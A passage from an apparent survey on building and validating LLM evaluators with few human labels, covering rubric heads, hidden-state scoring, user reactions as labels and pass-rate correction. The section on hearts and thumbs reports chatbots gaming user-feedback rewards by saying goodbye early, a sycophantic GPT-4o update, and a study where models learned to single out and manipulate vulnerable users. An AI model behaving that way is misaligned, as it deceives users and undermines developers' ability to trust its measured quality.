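Here $H$ is entropy, $m$ is the current estimate, $p$ is the experts' true split, and $y$ is the next label. The first term on the right is the expected disagreement among experts. The second is how much one more label would reveal about the true split. The method picks the replies with the largest second term.

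Lail tested the method on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with labels from 100 people on whether one sentence follows from the other. Lail gave it zero to ten labels per pair and let it select a tenth of the pairs for more. Choosing by ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, 83% more than the 8.2 units from choosing by total uncertainty. But simply choosing the pairs with the fewest labels worked about as well, removing 14.3 units. The fitted value of $\lambda$ was close to 5 for every pair, so the pairs differed almost only in how many labels they already had.

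The method therefore helps little when no reply has any labels, unless the developer knows that the judge is less reliable on some subjects than on others. It becomes useful once some replies have several labels and others have none.

Asking the judge how confident it is doesn't work either. In another experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra predicted the rolls of loaded dice from written descriptions. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, and 15 when the description was so detailed that its predictions were almost perfect.

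Developers can also change what they ask experts to do. In *Beyond Labels* (2026), annotators rank several examples or select one from a group instead of labelling them one at a time. This cut the number of interactions by up to 85%, but the annotators were simulations based on human data, and ranking a group takes longer than giving a single verdict.

### A few weights on top of a rubric

A prompted judge can score a reply on several criteria, and a much smaller model, called a head, can learn from labels how to combine the scores. The simplest head multiplies each score $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds a constant:

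$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Suppose the judge gives the "it depends on your situation" reply 5 for politeness, 4 for accuracy and 1 for asking about the user's circumstances. The plain average is 3.3. If the coach's labels lead to weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, with $b$ at zero, the score falls to 2.3. Training only has to find the three weights and $b$, whereas an LLM has billions of parameters.

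Kola, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *SAJA*, built such a system at Microsoft. A single call to GPT-4.1 produces all the scores, and the head trains in under a minute on an ordinary processor. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, the head raised GPT-4.1's Spearman correlation with those ratings from 0.60 to 0.74. A small open model with a head reached 0.70, higher than GPT-4.1 without one.

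The researchers recommend 100–500 labels, but their main results used more. The SummEval head trained on about 1,300 summaries. With only about 260 of them, its Pearson correlation was 0.78, nearly as good as the 0.81 with all of them. GPT-4.1's own score had a correlation of 0.67. A hundred labels were enough for five simpler classification tasks, such as recognizing hate speech, where the average F1 was 0.88.

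MT-Bench was much harder. There, the researchers measured AUC, the chance that an evaluator ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. With about 400 labels, the AUC was 0.46, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. It reached 0.75 with about 1,000 labels and 0.82 with about 2,000. A much simpler method, which used only the difference between the two replies' overall scores, reached 0.88.

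The head raised accuracy on MT-Bench from 78% to 86%, but the gain depended on the type of head. Kola and colleagues tried six, and four were less accurate than GPT-4.1 alone. The best, a linear support vector machine, reached 86%, while logistic regression, a very similar method, reached only 69%. Both had an AUC of 0.82, so they probably ranked the pairs about equally well and differed mainly in their cut-offs. A developer with a few hundred labels should compare any head with the judge's plain overall score before using it.

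### Different annotators, different weights

Some annotators are stricter than others, and some care more about particular criteria. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-RUBRIC*, therefore gave each annotator a separate set of adjustments. Their system asks GPT-3.5 nine questions about a conversation, covering things like citations, conciseness and overall satisfaction. The probabilities of all the possible answers form a vector $\mathbf{x}$, which goes into a small neural network. The first layer for annotator $a$ is

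$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma\big((W + W^a)[1; \mathbf{x}]\big)$$

All annotators share the weights $W$, while $W^a$ contains the adjustments for one annotator. Training first teaches the network to predict each annotator's answers to all nine questions, then focuses on overall satisfaction, rated from 1 to 4.

This approach is useful before a release because the network was trained without real conversations. An LLM played both the user and the assistant in 250 conversations about Microsoft's cloud service, and 24 annotators supplied 741 sets of ratings. The researchers then tested the network on 223 conversations with real people.

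| Prediction of overall satisfaction | Typical error | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's own rating | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| The same rating, adjusted for each annotator | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| All nine questions | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| All nine, plus the annotator's own answers to eight | 0.29 | 0.72 |

The typical error of 0.42 looks too low for a correlation of 0.35. Predictions with that correlation can explain at most 12% of the variation in the ratings, which would leave a typical error of at least 0.74 here. The researchers may have calculated the two measures differently, for example by averaging the correlations of individual annotators. Kola and colleagues found Pearson correlations of 0.24 to 0.36 on the same collection of conversations, so it is safer to assume that the predictions were fairly weak.

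More labels probably wouldn't have helped much, because performance was already reasonable with a fifth of the training data and leveled off as the amount approached the full set. The main weakness seems to have been GPT-3.5's answers, since the last row shows that the network predicted satisfaction well when given the annotator's answers to the other eight questions. A newer model might do much better than GPT-3.5.

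The correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.20 without the individual adjustments. A hospital with several doctors might want such adjustments, but the coach is the only grader and doesn't need them.

### BoRP: a score from the model's internal numbers

The score an LLM writes contains much less information than the model computed to produce it. At each token, an LLM produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state, from which it predicts the next token. At Alibaba, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (*BoRP*, 2026) trained an evaluator on these numbers to score users' satisfaction with a whole conversation from 1 to 5.

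The system gives the model two prompts with the same conversation and the same rubric. One prompt ends with the score 5 and the other with the score 1. The system takes the hidden state at the last token of each prompt and subtracts one from the other:

$$\mathbf{v} = h(P_{\text{pos}}) - h(P_{\text{neg}})$$

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, one for the topic and one for how well the score fits the conversation. If the two states were (4.0, 0.9) and (4.0, 0.2), subtracting the second from the first would give (0, 0.7), which removes the topic. But the hidden states of Qwen3-14B, the main model in the study, contain 5,120 numbers, and subtraction probably removes only part of the information about the topic.

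Alibaba had no rubric at first, so the system looked for very good and very bad conversations in unlabelled traffic. It used a generic pair of prompts and ranked the conversations by a polarization index:

$$\text{PI} = Z(\|\mathbf{v}\|_2) \times \frac{\|\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{c}\|_1}{\mu}$$

The first factor is the length of the difference vector, in standard deviations above or below the average. Longer vectors tended to go with more satisfied users. The second factor is the vector's distance from the average vector $\mathbf{c}$, divided by the typical distance $\mu$. Very good and very bad conversations tended to be far from $\mathbf{c}$. If a vector's length is two standard deviations above average and its distance is 1.5 times the typical one, the index is 2 × 1.5 = 3. If the length is two standard deviations below average instead, the index is −3.

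Qwen3-Max, a larger model, then compared conversations from the two extremes and drafted a rubric. It did this three times with different examples and merged the drafts. Experts reviewed the merged rubric and used it to score 700 conversations. Their scores agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.90.

### Fitting the score to 700 labels

The final step is a regression from the difference vector, now computed with the finished rubric, to the experts' scores. It also uses the vector's length and its distance from the average, which makes 5,122 inputs. With so many inputs and only 700 labels, ordinary linear regression could match every training label and still fail on new conversations. Sun and colleagues used partial least squares, which first reduces the inputs to five combinations. The first combination uses the weights

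$$\mathbf{w}_1 = \arg\max_{\|\mathbf{w}\|=1} \text{Cov}(X\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{y})$$

where each row of $X$ contains the inputs for one conversation and $\mathbf{y}$ contains the experts' scores. In other words, it is the combination that varies most closely with the scores. The method finds the other four in the same way from what is left, then predicts the score from all five.

To test this, the researchers divided the 700 conversations into five groups and scored each group with a regression trained on the other four. The table compares the results with those from prompted judges and from M-Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for judging.

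| Evaluator | Underlying model | Trained on the experts' labels? | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoRP | Qwen3-14B | Yes | 0.80 |
| BoRP | Qwen3-8B | Yes | 0.73 |
| Prompted judge | Qwen3-Max | No | 0.73 |
| Prompted judge | Qwen3-14B | No | 0.62 |
| BoRP | Qwen2.5-14B | Yes | 0.69 |
| Prompted judge | Qwen2.5-14B | No | 0.57 |
| M-Prometheus | Qwen2.5-14B | No | 0.49 |

The researchers attribute the gap between 0.69 and 0.49 to their judging method, since both evaluators use the same underlying model. But only BoRP had learned from the experts' labels. A fairer test would have trained M-Prometheus on those labels too, or fitted a small head to the prompted judge's scores.

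M-Prometheus is also a weak comparison here because it did worse than the ordinary model it came from. Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *M-Prometheus*, trained it on examples that GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written in six languages. M-Prometheus writes its reasons before the score, and the underlying model does worse in that order. When Sun and colleagues asked the untrained Qwen2.5-14B for reasons first, its alpha fell from 0.57 to 0.25.

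M-Prometheus does better on other tasks. Its largest version chose the better reply 77% of the time on MM-Eval, a multilingual test, compared with 68% for the model it came from and 72% for GPT-4o. Its ratings of literary translations had a correlation of 0.48 with people's ratings, up from 0.31. However, it lost two or three points on RewardBench. Portuguese is one of its training languages, so the kettle shop could try it on the first day of its Portuguese service. The shop would still need labels to find out whether M-Prometheus applied the shop's policy correctly.

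Most of the conversations available for training BoRP had middling scores, so the researchers used fewer of those and repeated the extreme ones. Without this step, alpha fell from 0.80 to 0.62. It fell to 0.55 when they replaced partial least squares with a method that ignores the labels when choosing combinations, probably because conversations differ most in their topics.

BoRP did less well on HelpSteer2, where the researchers fitted a new regression for each quality with 500–1,200 labels. Its alpha was 0.70 for verbosity and 0.75 for complexity, but only 0.54 for coherence and 0.50 for correctness. A judge that reasons step by step may be better at checking facts. For verbosity, the automatically drafted rubric worked nearly as well as the official one, with an alpha of 0.67.

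### Costs and limits of BoRP

The 8-billion-parameter version costs about $4 per 100,000 conversations because it doesn't generate any text. The published figure for Qwen3-Max is $124, which seems to cover only the input. Including the 200 tokens the judge generates would bring it to about $160. The saving matters to Alibaba, but not to a service as small as the kettle shop.

Changing the underlying model requires no new labels, because the same 700 can train a new regression. Moving from Qwen2.5-14B to Qwen3-14B this way raised alpha from 0.69 to 0.80. The system can also compare the score from a middle layer of the model with the score from the last layer. Conversations with a large gap between the two scores had larger errors, so they are good candidates for human review.

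But developers can't use BoRP before a release, because it finds its examples in existing traffic. Its rubric also scores how users react, giving a 5 for explicit praise and a 1 for insults or total rejection. A customer who thanked the chatbot for the "seven years" reply would therefore raise its score. BoRP also requires access to a model's hidden states, which most commercial services don't provide. All the main results come from the same 700 conversations, so they don't show how well the regression would work on later traffic.

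### Fine-tuning a small model

A few hundred labelled replies can also be enough to fine-tune a whole model if it is small. Wang and Lee (2026), in *More Human, More Efficient*, wrote 97 questions about the Singapore Prison Service and collected seven replies to each. Experts scored the 679 replies on six criteria, giving each reply two sets of scores. The researchers fine-tuned a quantised version of Qwen3-1.7B that stores each weight in 4 bits so that the model can run on one consumer graphics card.

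To get more training data from the same labels, the researchers made altered copies of the training examples. They reworded the instructions, changed the order of the question, source text and answer, and hid some of the less important words. The trained model's agreement with the experts, measured by alpha, was 0.58, compared with 0.25 for the best prompted GPT model.

That 0.58 is probably too high. The researchers made the copies before separating the training and test sets, so the model may have trained on reworded versions of the test examples. The best version without copies reached 0.44, which is a safer estimate and still well above 0.25, though other replies to the test questions may have appeared in training. Zangooei and colleagues also got large gains from labels on 396–700 replies per criterion, using a model nearly five times the size.

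Adding examples to the prompt was no substitute for training here. It lowered GPT-4o's alpha from 0.20 to 0.01.

### Learning from written reasons

A pass or fail label doesn't show which feature of the reply decided it, which was the problem with the toy evaluator. A short explanation, such as "fails because it never asks about the interest rate", removes much of that ambiguity.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, trained judges on such explanations. Their model plays two roles. As the student, it sees a conversation with two replies and writes a judgment. As the teacher, it reads the same text with the annotator's reason added to the prompt. Training makes the student's probabilities for each token more like the teacher's, using the loss

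$$L = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s_t, z)\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the student's input and everything it has generated before token $t$, $z$ is the reason, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the judgment. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The student's input never includes the reason, so the student has to learn to produce the right criterion without it.

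In one example, a student model comparing two stories assigned an 83% probability to naming originality as a criterion, but the annotator had cared about verifiable facts. The teacher model, with the annotator's reason in its prompt, shifted toward words such as "correctness" and "fidelity". In a sample of judgments, the names of criteria made up 0.4% of the tokens but accounted for 11% of the loss.

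The researchers got better results by training on only some of the tokens. For each one, they measured how much the reason reduced the model's uncertainty:

$$\Delta H_t = H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)) - H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t, z))$$

They kept only the 30% of tokens with the lowest values, which include those where the reason made the model consider more options. They think this teaches the model the idea behind a criterion instead of one word for it. The table compares this method with reinforcement learning that rewards only correct verdicts. The chat row comes from RM-Bench and the others from RewardBench 2.

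| Test | 4B, verdicts only | 4B, with reasons | 30B, verdicts only | 30B, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 68.9 | 78.0 | 74.1 | 80.5 |
| Factual accuracy | 62.7 | 70.7 | 71.8 | 79.2 |
| Focus on the question | 75.8 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 85.7 |
| Safety | 83.8 | 89.1 | 92.4 | 88.4 |
| Mathematics | 86.3 | 84.2 | 87.4 | 84.2 |

Annotators' reasons improved the results by 2 to 9 points where the judge had to decide what mattered. They didn't help with mathematics, where the criterion is obvious but hard to apply. These reasons were only one or two sentences long, yet they worked better than detailed rubrics that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for each example, which were nearly eight times as long.

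Hong and colleagues used HelpSteer3-Preference, a large existing dataset, so nobody knows whether the gains would be as large with a few hundred labels. But writing a sentence takes little extra time once the coach has reached a verdict, and the same sentences can help improve a prompted judge's rubric.

### What each method needs at the start

The methods differ more in what they need besides labels than in the number of labels.

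| Method | Conversations or examples | Human labels | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's selection method | A large unlabelled set from real traffic | 400–650 examples, each rated by at least two experts | A model that the developer can fine-tune |
| SAJA | Only the ones people label | 100–500 recommended, over 1,000 for MT-Bench | A rubric and any LLM |
| LLM-Rubric | Simulated ones are enough for training | 741 sets of ratings | A rubric and an LLM that reveals its probabilities |
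| BoRP | Real traffic in which users react to the replies | 700 | A model with accessible hidden states |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B | Replies to handwritten questions | 679 replies, two sets of scores each | A graphics card |
| Training on written reasons | Pairs of replies | Not tested with a few hundred | A reason for each verdict |

Before a release, the coach has no traffic to search, so its developers can't use BoRP or Google's method. They can start with a prompted judge that scores each criterion separately, and grade its verdicts on simulated conversations. Once they have 200 or 300 labels, they can fit a head to the saved scores with almost no compute. They should keep the head only if it beats the judge's own overall score on replies not used in training. Choosing replies by similarity becomes practical after the release, when there are enough real conversations to contain near-identical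 replies with opposite verdicts.

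## Can users' reactions stand in for labels?

After releasing a chatbot, a developer can collect users' reactions to its replies almost for free. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is explicit feedback, because the user means it as a rating. Implicit feedback is behavior, such as rephrasing a question, from which the developer has to infer the user's opinion. Both kinds are imperfect labels for correctness, because a user can be satisfied with a wrong reply or dissatisfied with a correct one.

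| Reaction | What it may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | The reply helped | Customers also like a promise the shop can't keep |
| Thumbs down | The reply was wrong or unhelpful | The customer may dislike the policy, not the reply |
| Rephrased question | The chatbot misunderstood | The customer may have left out a detail |
| Regenerated reply | The first reply was poor | The user may just want a second version |
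| Copied reply | The text was useful | The user may be copying it to correct it or to complain |
| Complaint | Something went wrong | The customer may be angry about the broken kettle |
| Request for a human agent | The chatbot failed | Some people ask for a person before reading anything |
| Return visit | The user liked the service | The first answer may not have worked |

Conversation length is ambiguous too. Sun and colleagues point out that a long conversation can mean the user is absorbed or confused. They also note that return visits come too late to guide quick changes.

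### Who clicks

Unhappy users may be more likely to click than happy ones. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and 80% of them are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied users and 5% of the dissatisfied ones click the matching thumb, the developer gets 8 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down. Satisfied users make up 80% of the total but give only 44% of the clicks. In general, their share of the clicks is

$$\frac{sa}{sa + (1-s)b}$$

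where $s$ is the share of users who are satisfied, and $a$ and $b$ are the click rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users.

Comparing two versions of the chatbot doesn't remove the problem. If satisfaction rises from 80% to 90%, the share of positive clicks rises to 64%. But if satisfaction stays at 80% and a more cheerful tone doubles the click rate of satisfied users, the share rises to 62%. The developer would see almost the same increase in both cases.

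A developer who knows how often satisfied and dissatisfied users click can correct for the difference. If 1 in 100 satisfied users clicks thumbs up and 1 in 20 dissatisfied users clicks thumbs down, then 8 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down represent 800 satisfied users and 200 dissatisfied ones. To find these rates, the developer has to ask a random sample of users, including those who never click, whether they were satisfied. Even then, the correction works only if the satisfied users who click had similar conversations to those who don't.

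Clicks are also scarce. At these rates, the kettle shop's 500 conversations a day would produce nine.

### Votes on Reddit

Before chatbots were common, social media offered a much larger supply of reactions. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained the DialogRPT models on 133 million pairs of replies. Most were pairs of Reddit comments ranked by one of three measures: upvotes minus downvotes, the number of direct replies, or the length of the discussion that followed.

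Comments posted early or in popular forums get more reactions regardless of quality. The researchers therefore trained DialogRPT only on pairs of replies to the same comment, posted within an hour of each other, with a clear gap in reactions. The training loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss. On new pairs, DialogRPT picked the comment with more net votes 68% of the time and the one with more direct replies 75% of the time.

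Gao and colleagues tested whether popularity matched people's preferences by having five people judge each of 1,000 pairs of chatbot replies. Together, the three popularity scores predicted the preferred reply only 63% of the time. Multiplying them by a score for how human the reply sounded raised this to 79%. The added score came from a classifier much like RUBER's, trained to tell real replies from random and machine-written ones. The comparison doesn't include the classifier's score alone, so it isn't clear how much the popularity scores contributed.

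The 1,000 judged pairs also set the weights of the three reactions: 1.0 for votes, 0.48 for the length of the discussion and −0.50 for direct replies. When votes and discussion length were equal, more direct replies indicated a worse answer. The kettle shop might find something similar, since a confusing answer about refunds also attracts questions.

### Reading the next message

Users comment on replies far more often in their next message than by clicking a feedback button. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations. In later turns, more than half the messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. But GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found only 36% of the feedback. Praise was also a poor guide to quality, because some users praised the chatbot for answering harmful requests it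 should have refused.

Dissatisfaction is harder to detect when the user doesn't express it. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used 107 English conversations with ChatGPT in which the users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came right after such a reply. The researchers measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 17.8% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect detector. A small trained model reached 33.1% from the user's message alone and 32.0% from the chatbot's reply alone, so the user's reaction was only slightly more informative than the reply. GPT-5.1 reached 25.9% from the message and 20.3% from the reply.

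Users' reactions don't always make clear whether they are satisfied. One user who asked for "10 more" ideas and then "5 more" was dissatisfied, but a Japanese user who corrected the chatbot about a television program was not. Adding the user's previous message often helped in English but not consistently in Polish, Spanish or Japanese, although those samples were tiny.

SPUR, a method from 2024, looks at the whole conversation instead. An LLM compares conversations with satisfied and dissatisfied users, writes a rubric from the differences, and uses it to score new conversations. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) tested SPUR on three collections of conversations labelled satisfied, neutral or dissatisfied, and found it only 48–56% accurate. This task was harder than the one SPUR was designed for, because SPUR has no neutral category and the researchers had to treat scores near zero as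 neutral.

### Do complaints improve training?

Liu and colleagues also tested complaints as training material for chatbots. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to questions on which users had complained, seeing either the question alone or both the question and the complaint. The researchers trained Vicuna 7B on 20,000 of these answers. They also tried encouraging the replies that users had liked and discouraging the ones they hadn't. GPT-4 scored the resulting models on MT-Bench and on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions.

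| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Liked and disliked replies | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers, complaint not shown | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers, complaint shown | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaints improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench questions already state precisely what the user wants, so a model trained to guess unspoken wishes follows those instructions less closely.

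Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the judges instead. They had Gemini 3 Flash insert errors into good answers, then asked two models to improve the answers with and without feedback about the errors. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the two versions in cases where only the one written with feedback had fixed the error. It preferred the corrected answer in 81% of the smaller model's cases but only 55% of the larger model's.

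Feedback from real conversations also raised the share of problems fixed, from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53%. These figures are less reliable because an LLM decided whether each problem was fixed, and its agreement with human checks on real conversations was low (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the inserted errors).

The disagreement arises partly because some judges don't see users' corrections. In Liu and colleagues' data, answers written using the user's complaint won only 19% of comparisons against answers written without it when the reward model was given only the original question. They won 48% when it was also given the complaint, which is still no advantage. Some complaints also apply only to the person making them. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan hasn't shown that the first recipe was bad. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an LLM to filter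 out such cases, and it kept only 48% of the negative feedback.

Other results are more encouraging. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on feedback in real conversations, without annotator-labelled preference pairs. They matched or beat conventional reward models, including some with 70 billion parameters. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) used the user's next message in the way Hong and colleagues used annotators' reasons. The model reassesses its reply after seeing the message and is trained on the difference. This improved chatbots on standard benchmarks. Much of the noise probably averages out over a large, varied collection of conversations, which a small shop doesn't have.

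Developers can also record behavior that users don't think of as feedback. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tracked the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers as they read chatbot replies. These signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. However, few customers would let a shop track their gaze through a webcam.

### Hearts and thumbs as rewards

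*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained an evaluator on the heart reactions users gave its chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages got a heart, so the 100,000 hearts in the training data correspond to roughly 100 million messages. The other 900,000 training examples were replies without a heart, which the evaluator learned to score low even though most were probably fine.

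The evaluator predicted hearts very well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried each version. Hearts were also somewhat related to longer-term satisfaction. New users whose share of hearted replies was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

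Meta then used the evaluator's score as one of three rewards for training the chatbot, beside helpfulness and safety.

| Weight of the heart score | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye early, and with the higher weight it sometimes said it in every turn. The evaluator also gave some valid refusals low scores, and removing unsafe examples from its training data hardly helped.

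OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to this behavior. Users who tried the new version before launch seemed to like it, so OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

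Average ratings can hide worse behavior. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained LLMs on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else.

Users' reactions are safer as a check on an evaluator than as its only training data. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's social chatbots. On user conversations, a reward model rated version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but in a live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The developers concluded that they had trained the chatbot too heavily on the reward model's score, and they now try to keep such win rates below 65%.

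### Testing a signal with 200 labels

A developer can check whether a reaction tracks quality by grading a small sample of replies. Suppose the kettle shop wants to know whether a rephrased question means that the previous reply was bad. It picks 100 random replies that customers followed with a rephrased question and 100 that they didn't. Someone grades all 200 without seeing what the customer did next. If 30 of the first group fail and 10 of the second, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 9 to 31, so a rephrased question is some evidence that the previous reply was bad.

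A rephrased question would still be a poor label, because treating every one as a fail would be wrong 70% of the time. It would also miss three quarters of the failures if customers rephrase after 10% of replies, since 1,000 replies would include 30 failures followed by a rephrased question and 90 that weren't. The shop could instead use rephrasing to choose replies for people to label, because a reviewer would find failures three times as often among replies followed by a rephrased question as among the rest. It would still need to include some random replies to find failures that customers don't notice.

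The shop should also repeat the test for different kinds of request. A thumbs-down may be a reliable sign of failure when customers ask about delivery times but an unreliable one when they ask for refunds they aren't owed.

### First launches and second products

Reactions can't provide the conversations a team lacks before its first release. They don't help much in a small pilot either. With five conversations a day, the kettle shop would get about one click every 11 days. Someone could read and grade all five each day instead.

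A company launching a second chatbot is better placed if its first is busy, because it can train an evaluator on reactions to the first and test it on a few hundred labelled replies from the second. It also has some idea of how often satisfied and dissatisfied customers click. For example, the shop's English conversations might help it start an evaluator for Portuguese, but it should check whether Portuguese-speaking customers show dissatisfaction in the same ways.

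## How can a few labels show whether the evaluator is good enough?

An evaluator can report the right average while misjudging many individual replies. The judge in the earlier table of 100 replies had exactly the right pass rate but caught only 6 of the 20 bad replies. A judge can also be right on 95% of replies and still get the pass rate wrong by 5 points, if all its mistakes go in the same direction. That error may be larger than the difference between two versions of a chatbot.

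Developers who use an evaluator to block bad replies need its individual verdicts to be right. Those who only compare this month's chatbot with last month's need the average of the verdicts to be right, and they can correct that average even if the evaluator is mediocre. Checking either requires a calibration set, a collection of replies that have both a human label and the evaluator's verdict.

### Checking single verdicts

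A developer usually needs to know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, not just its Cohen's kappa, which sums up the judge in one number. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of good replies that the judge passes, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of bad replies that it fails.

Rejecting a poor judge takes far fewer labels than approving a good one. If a judge catches 5 of 20 bad replies, its true specificity is plausibly between 11% and 47%, so the budgeting coach can drop it. If it catches 54 of 60, the range is 80% to 95%, just enough to show that it catches at least four in five. When 17% of replies are bad, the coach would have to grade about 350 random replies to find 60 bad ones.

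### Correcting a pass rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978 and was first meant for imperfect medical tests. Let $\theta$ be the true pass rate. The judge passes a share $q_1$ of the good replies and wrongly passes a share $1-q_0$ of the bad ones, so its raw pass rate is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

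Solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 replies, with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$. The corrected rate is 0.5 / 0.6, or 83.3%. The raw rate is too low because good replies are so common that the judge wrongly fails about 833 of them, while wrongly passing only 500 bad ones. If the true rate were below 75%, the same judge's raw rate would be too high. The raw rate also understates improvements, since a real gain of 10 points raises it by only 6.

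The correction is only as good as the estimates of $q_1$ and $q_0$. Its variance is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of judged replies, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of bad and good replies in the calibration set. With 50 of each, the three terms on top are 0.000016, 0.000117 and 0.00125. Dividing their sum by 0.36 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.062, so the 95% interval is about 12 points either way. With 500 of each, it shrinks to about 4 points. (Lee and colleagues' full formula also adjusts for small samples, which makes the interval slightly wider.)

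With 50 of each, the third term makes up 90% of the total. Most replies are good, so a small error in the estimate of how often the judge fails good replies has a large effect. Having the judge score a million replies instead of 10,000 would hardly help, because the first term is already tiny.

Splitting the 100 labels evenly between good and bad replies is therefore inefficient here. Lee and colleagues' rule gives a split of about 70 good and 30 bad, which narrows the interval to 11 points. They propose starting with about ten of each to get rough error rates. But the coach can't tell which replies are good before grading them, and grading 100 random replies, about 83 of which would be good, gives an equally narrow interval.

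Lee and colleagues tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between replies from two anonymous chatbots. GPT-4.1-mini judged the replies of six older chatbots, with 10% of the human votes as the calibration set. The correction removed nearly all the bias in the chatbots' win rates. The 95% intervals contained the true rate 95–99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate chatbots of similar quality.

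### Is the judge worth using at all?

The coach could also ignore the judge, grade 100 random replies by hand, and report their pass rate. That estimate would be more precise than the corrected one, even though the judge has scored 10,000 replies. At a true rate of 83.3%, its interval would be 7.3 points either way, compared with 11 or 12 points for the correction.

Lee and colleagues work out when this happens. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad replies ($q_0 = q_1 = q$) and there are plenty of labels and judged replies, the correction beats hand grading only when

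$$\theta(1-\theta) \ge \frac{q(1-q)}{(2q-1)^2}$$

At a pass rate of 83%, the judge has to be right on about 90% of both passing and failing replies. At 99%, it has to be right on slightly more than 99% of both, so few judges will qualify if the chatbot rarely fails.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the two sources better. People grade a random sample of $m$ replies, and the average difference between their verdicts $y$ and the judge's verdicts $\hat{y}$ corrects the judge's overall pass rate:

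$$\hat{\theta} = p + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(y_j - \hat{y}_j)$$

Suppose the judge passes 80% of all the replies. On the 100 replies that the coach also grades, the judge passes 77 and the coach passes 80. The judge was 3 points too strict on this sample, so the estimate is 80% + 3% = 83%. The coach's own 80% was probably too low, because the judge's lower pass rate on the sample suggests that it contained more bad replies than usual.

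A weak judge's verdicts are poor evidence of it, though. A tuned version, called PPI++, therefore multiplies the adjustment by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(p - \bar{\hat{y}})$$

The bars denote averages over the graded sample. At $\lambda = 0$ the judge has no influence, and at $\lambda = 1$ the formula is ordinary PPI. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate in the example is 81.5%.

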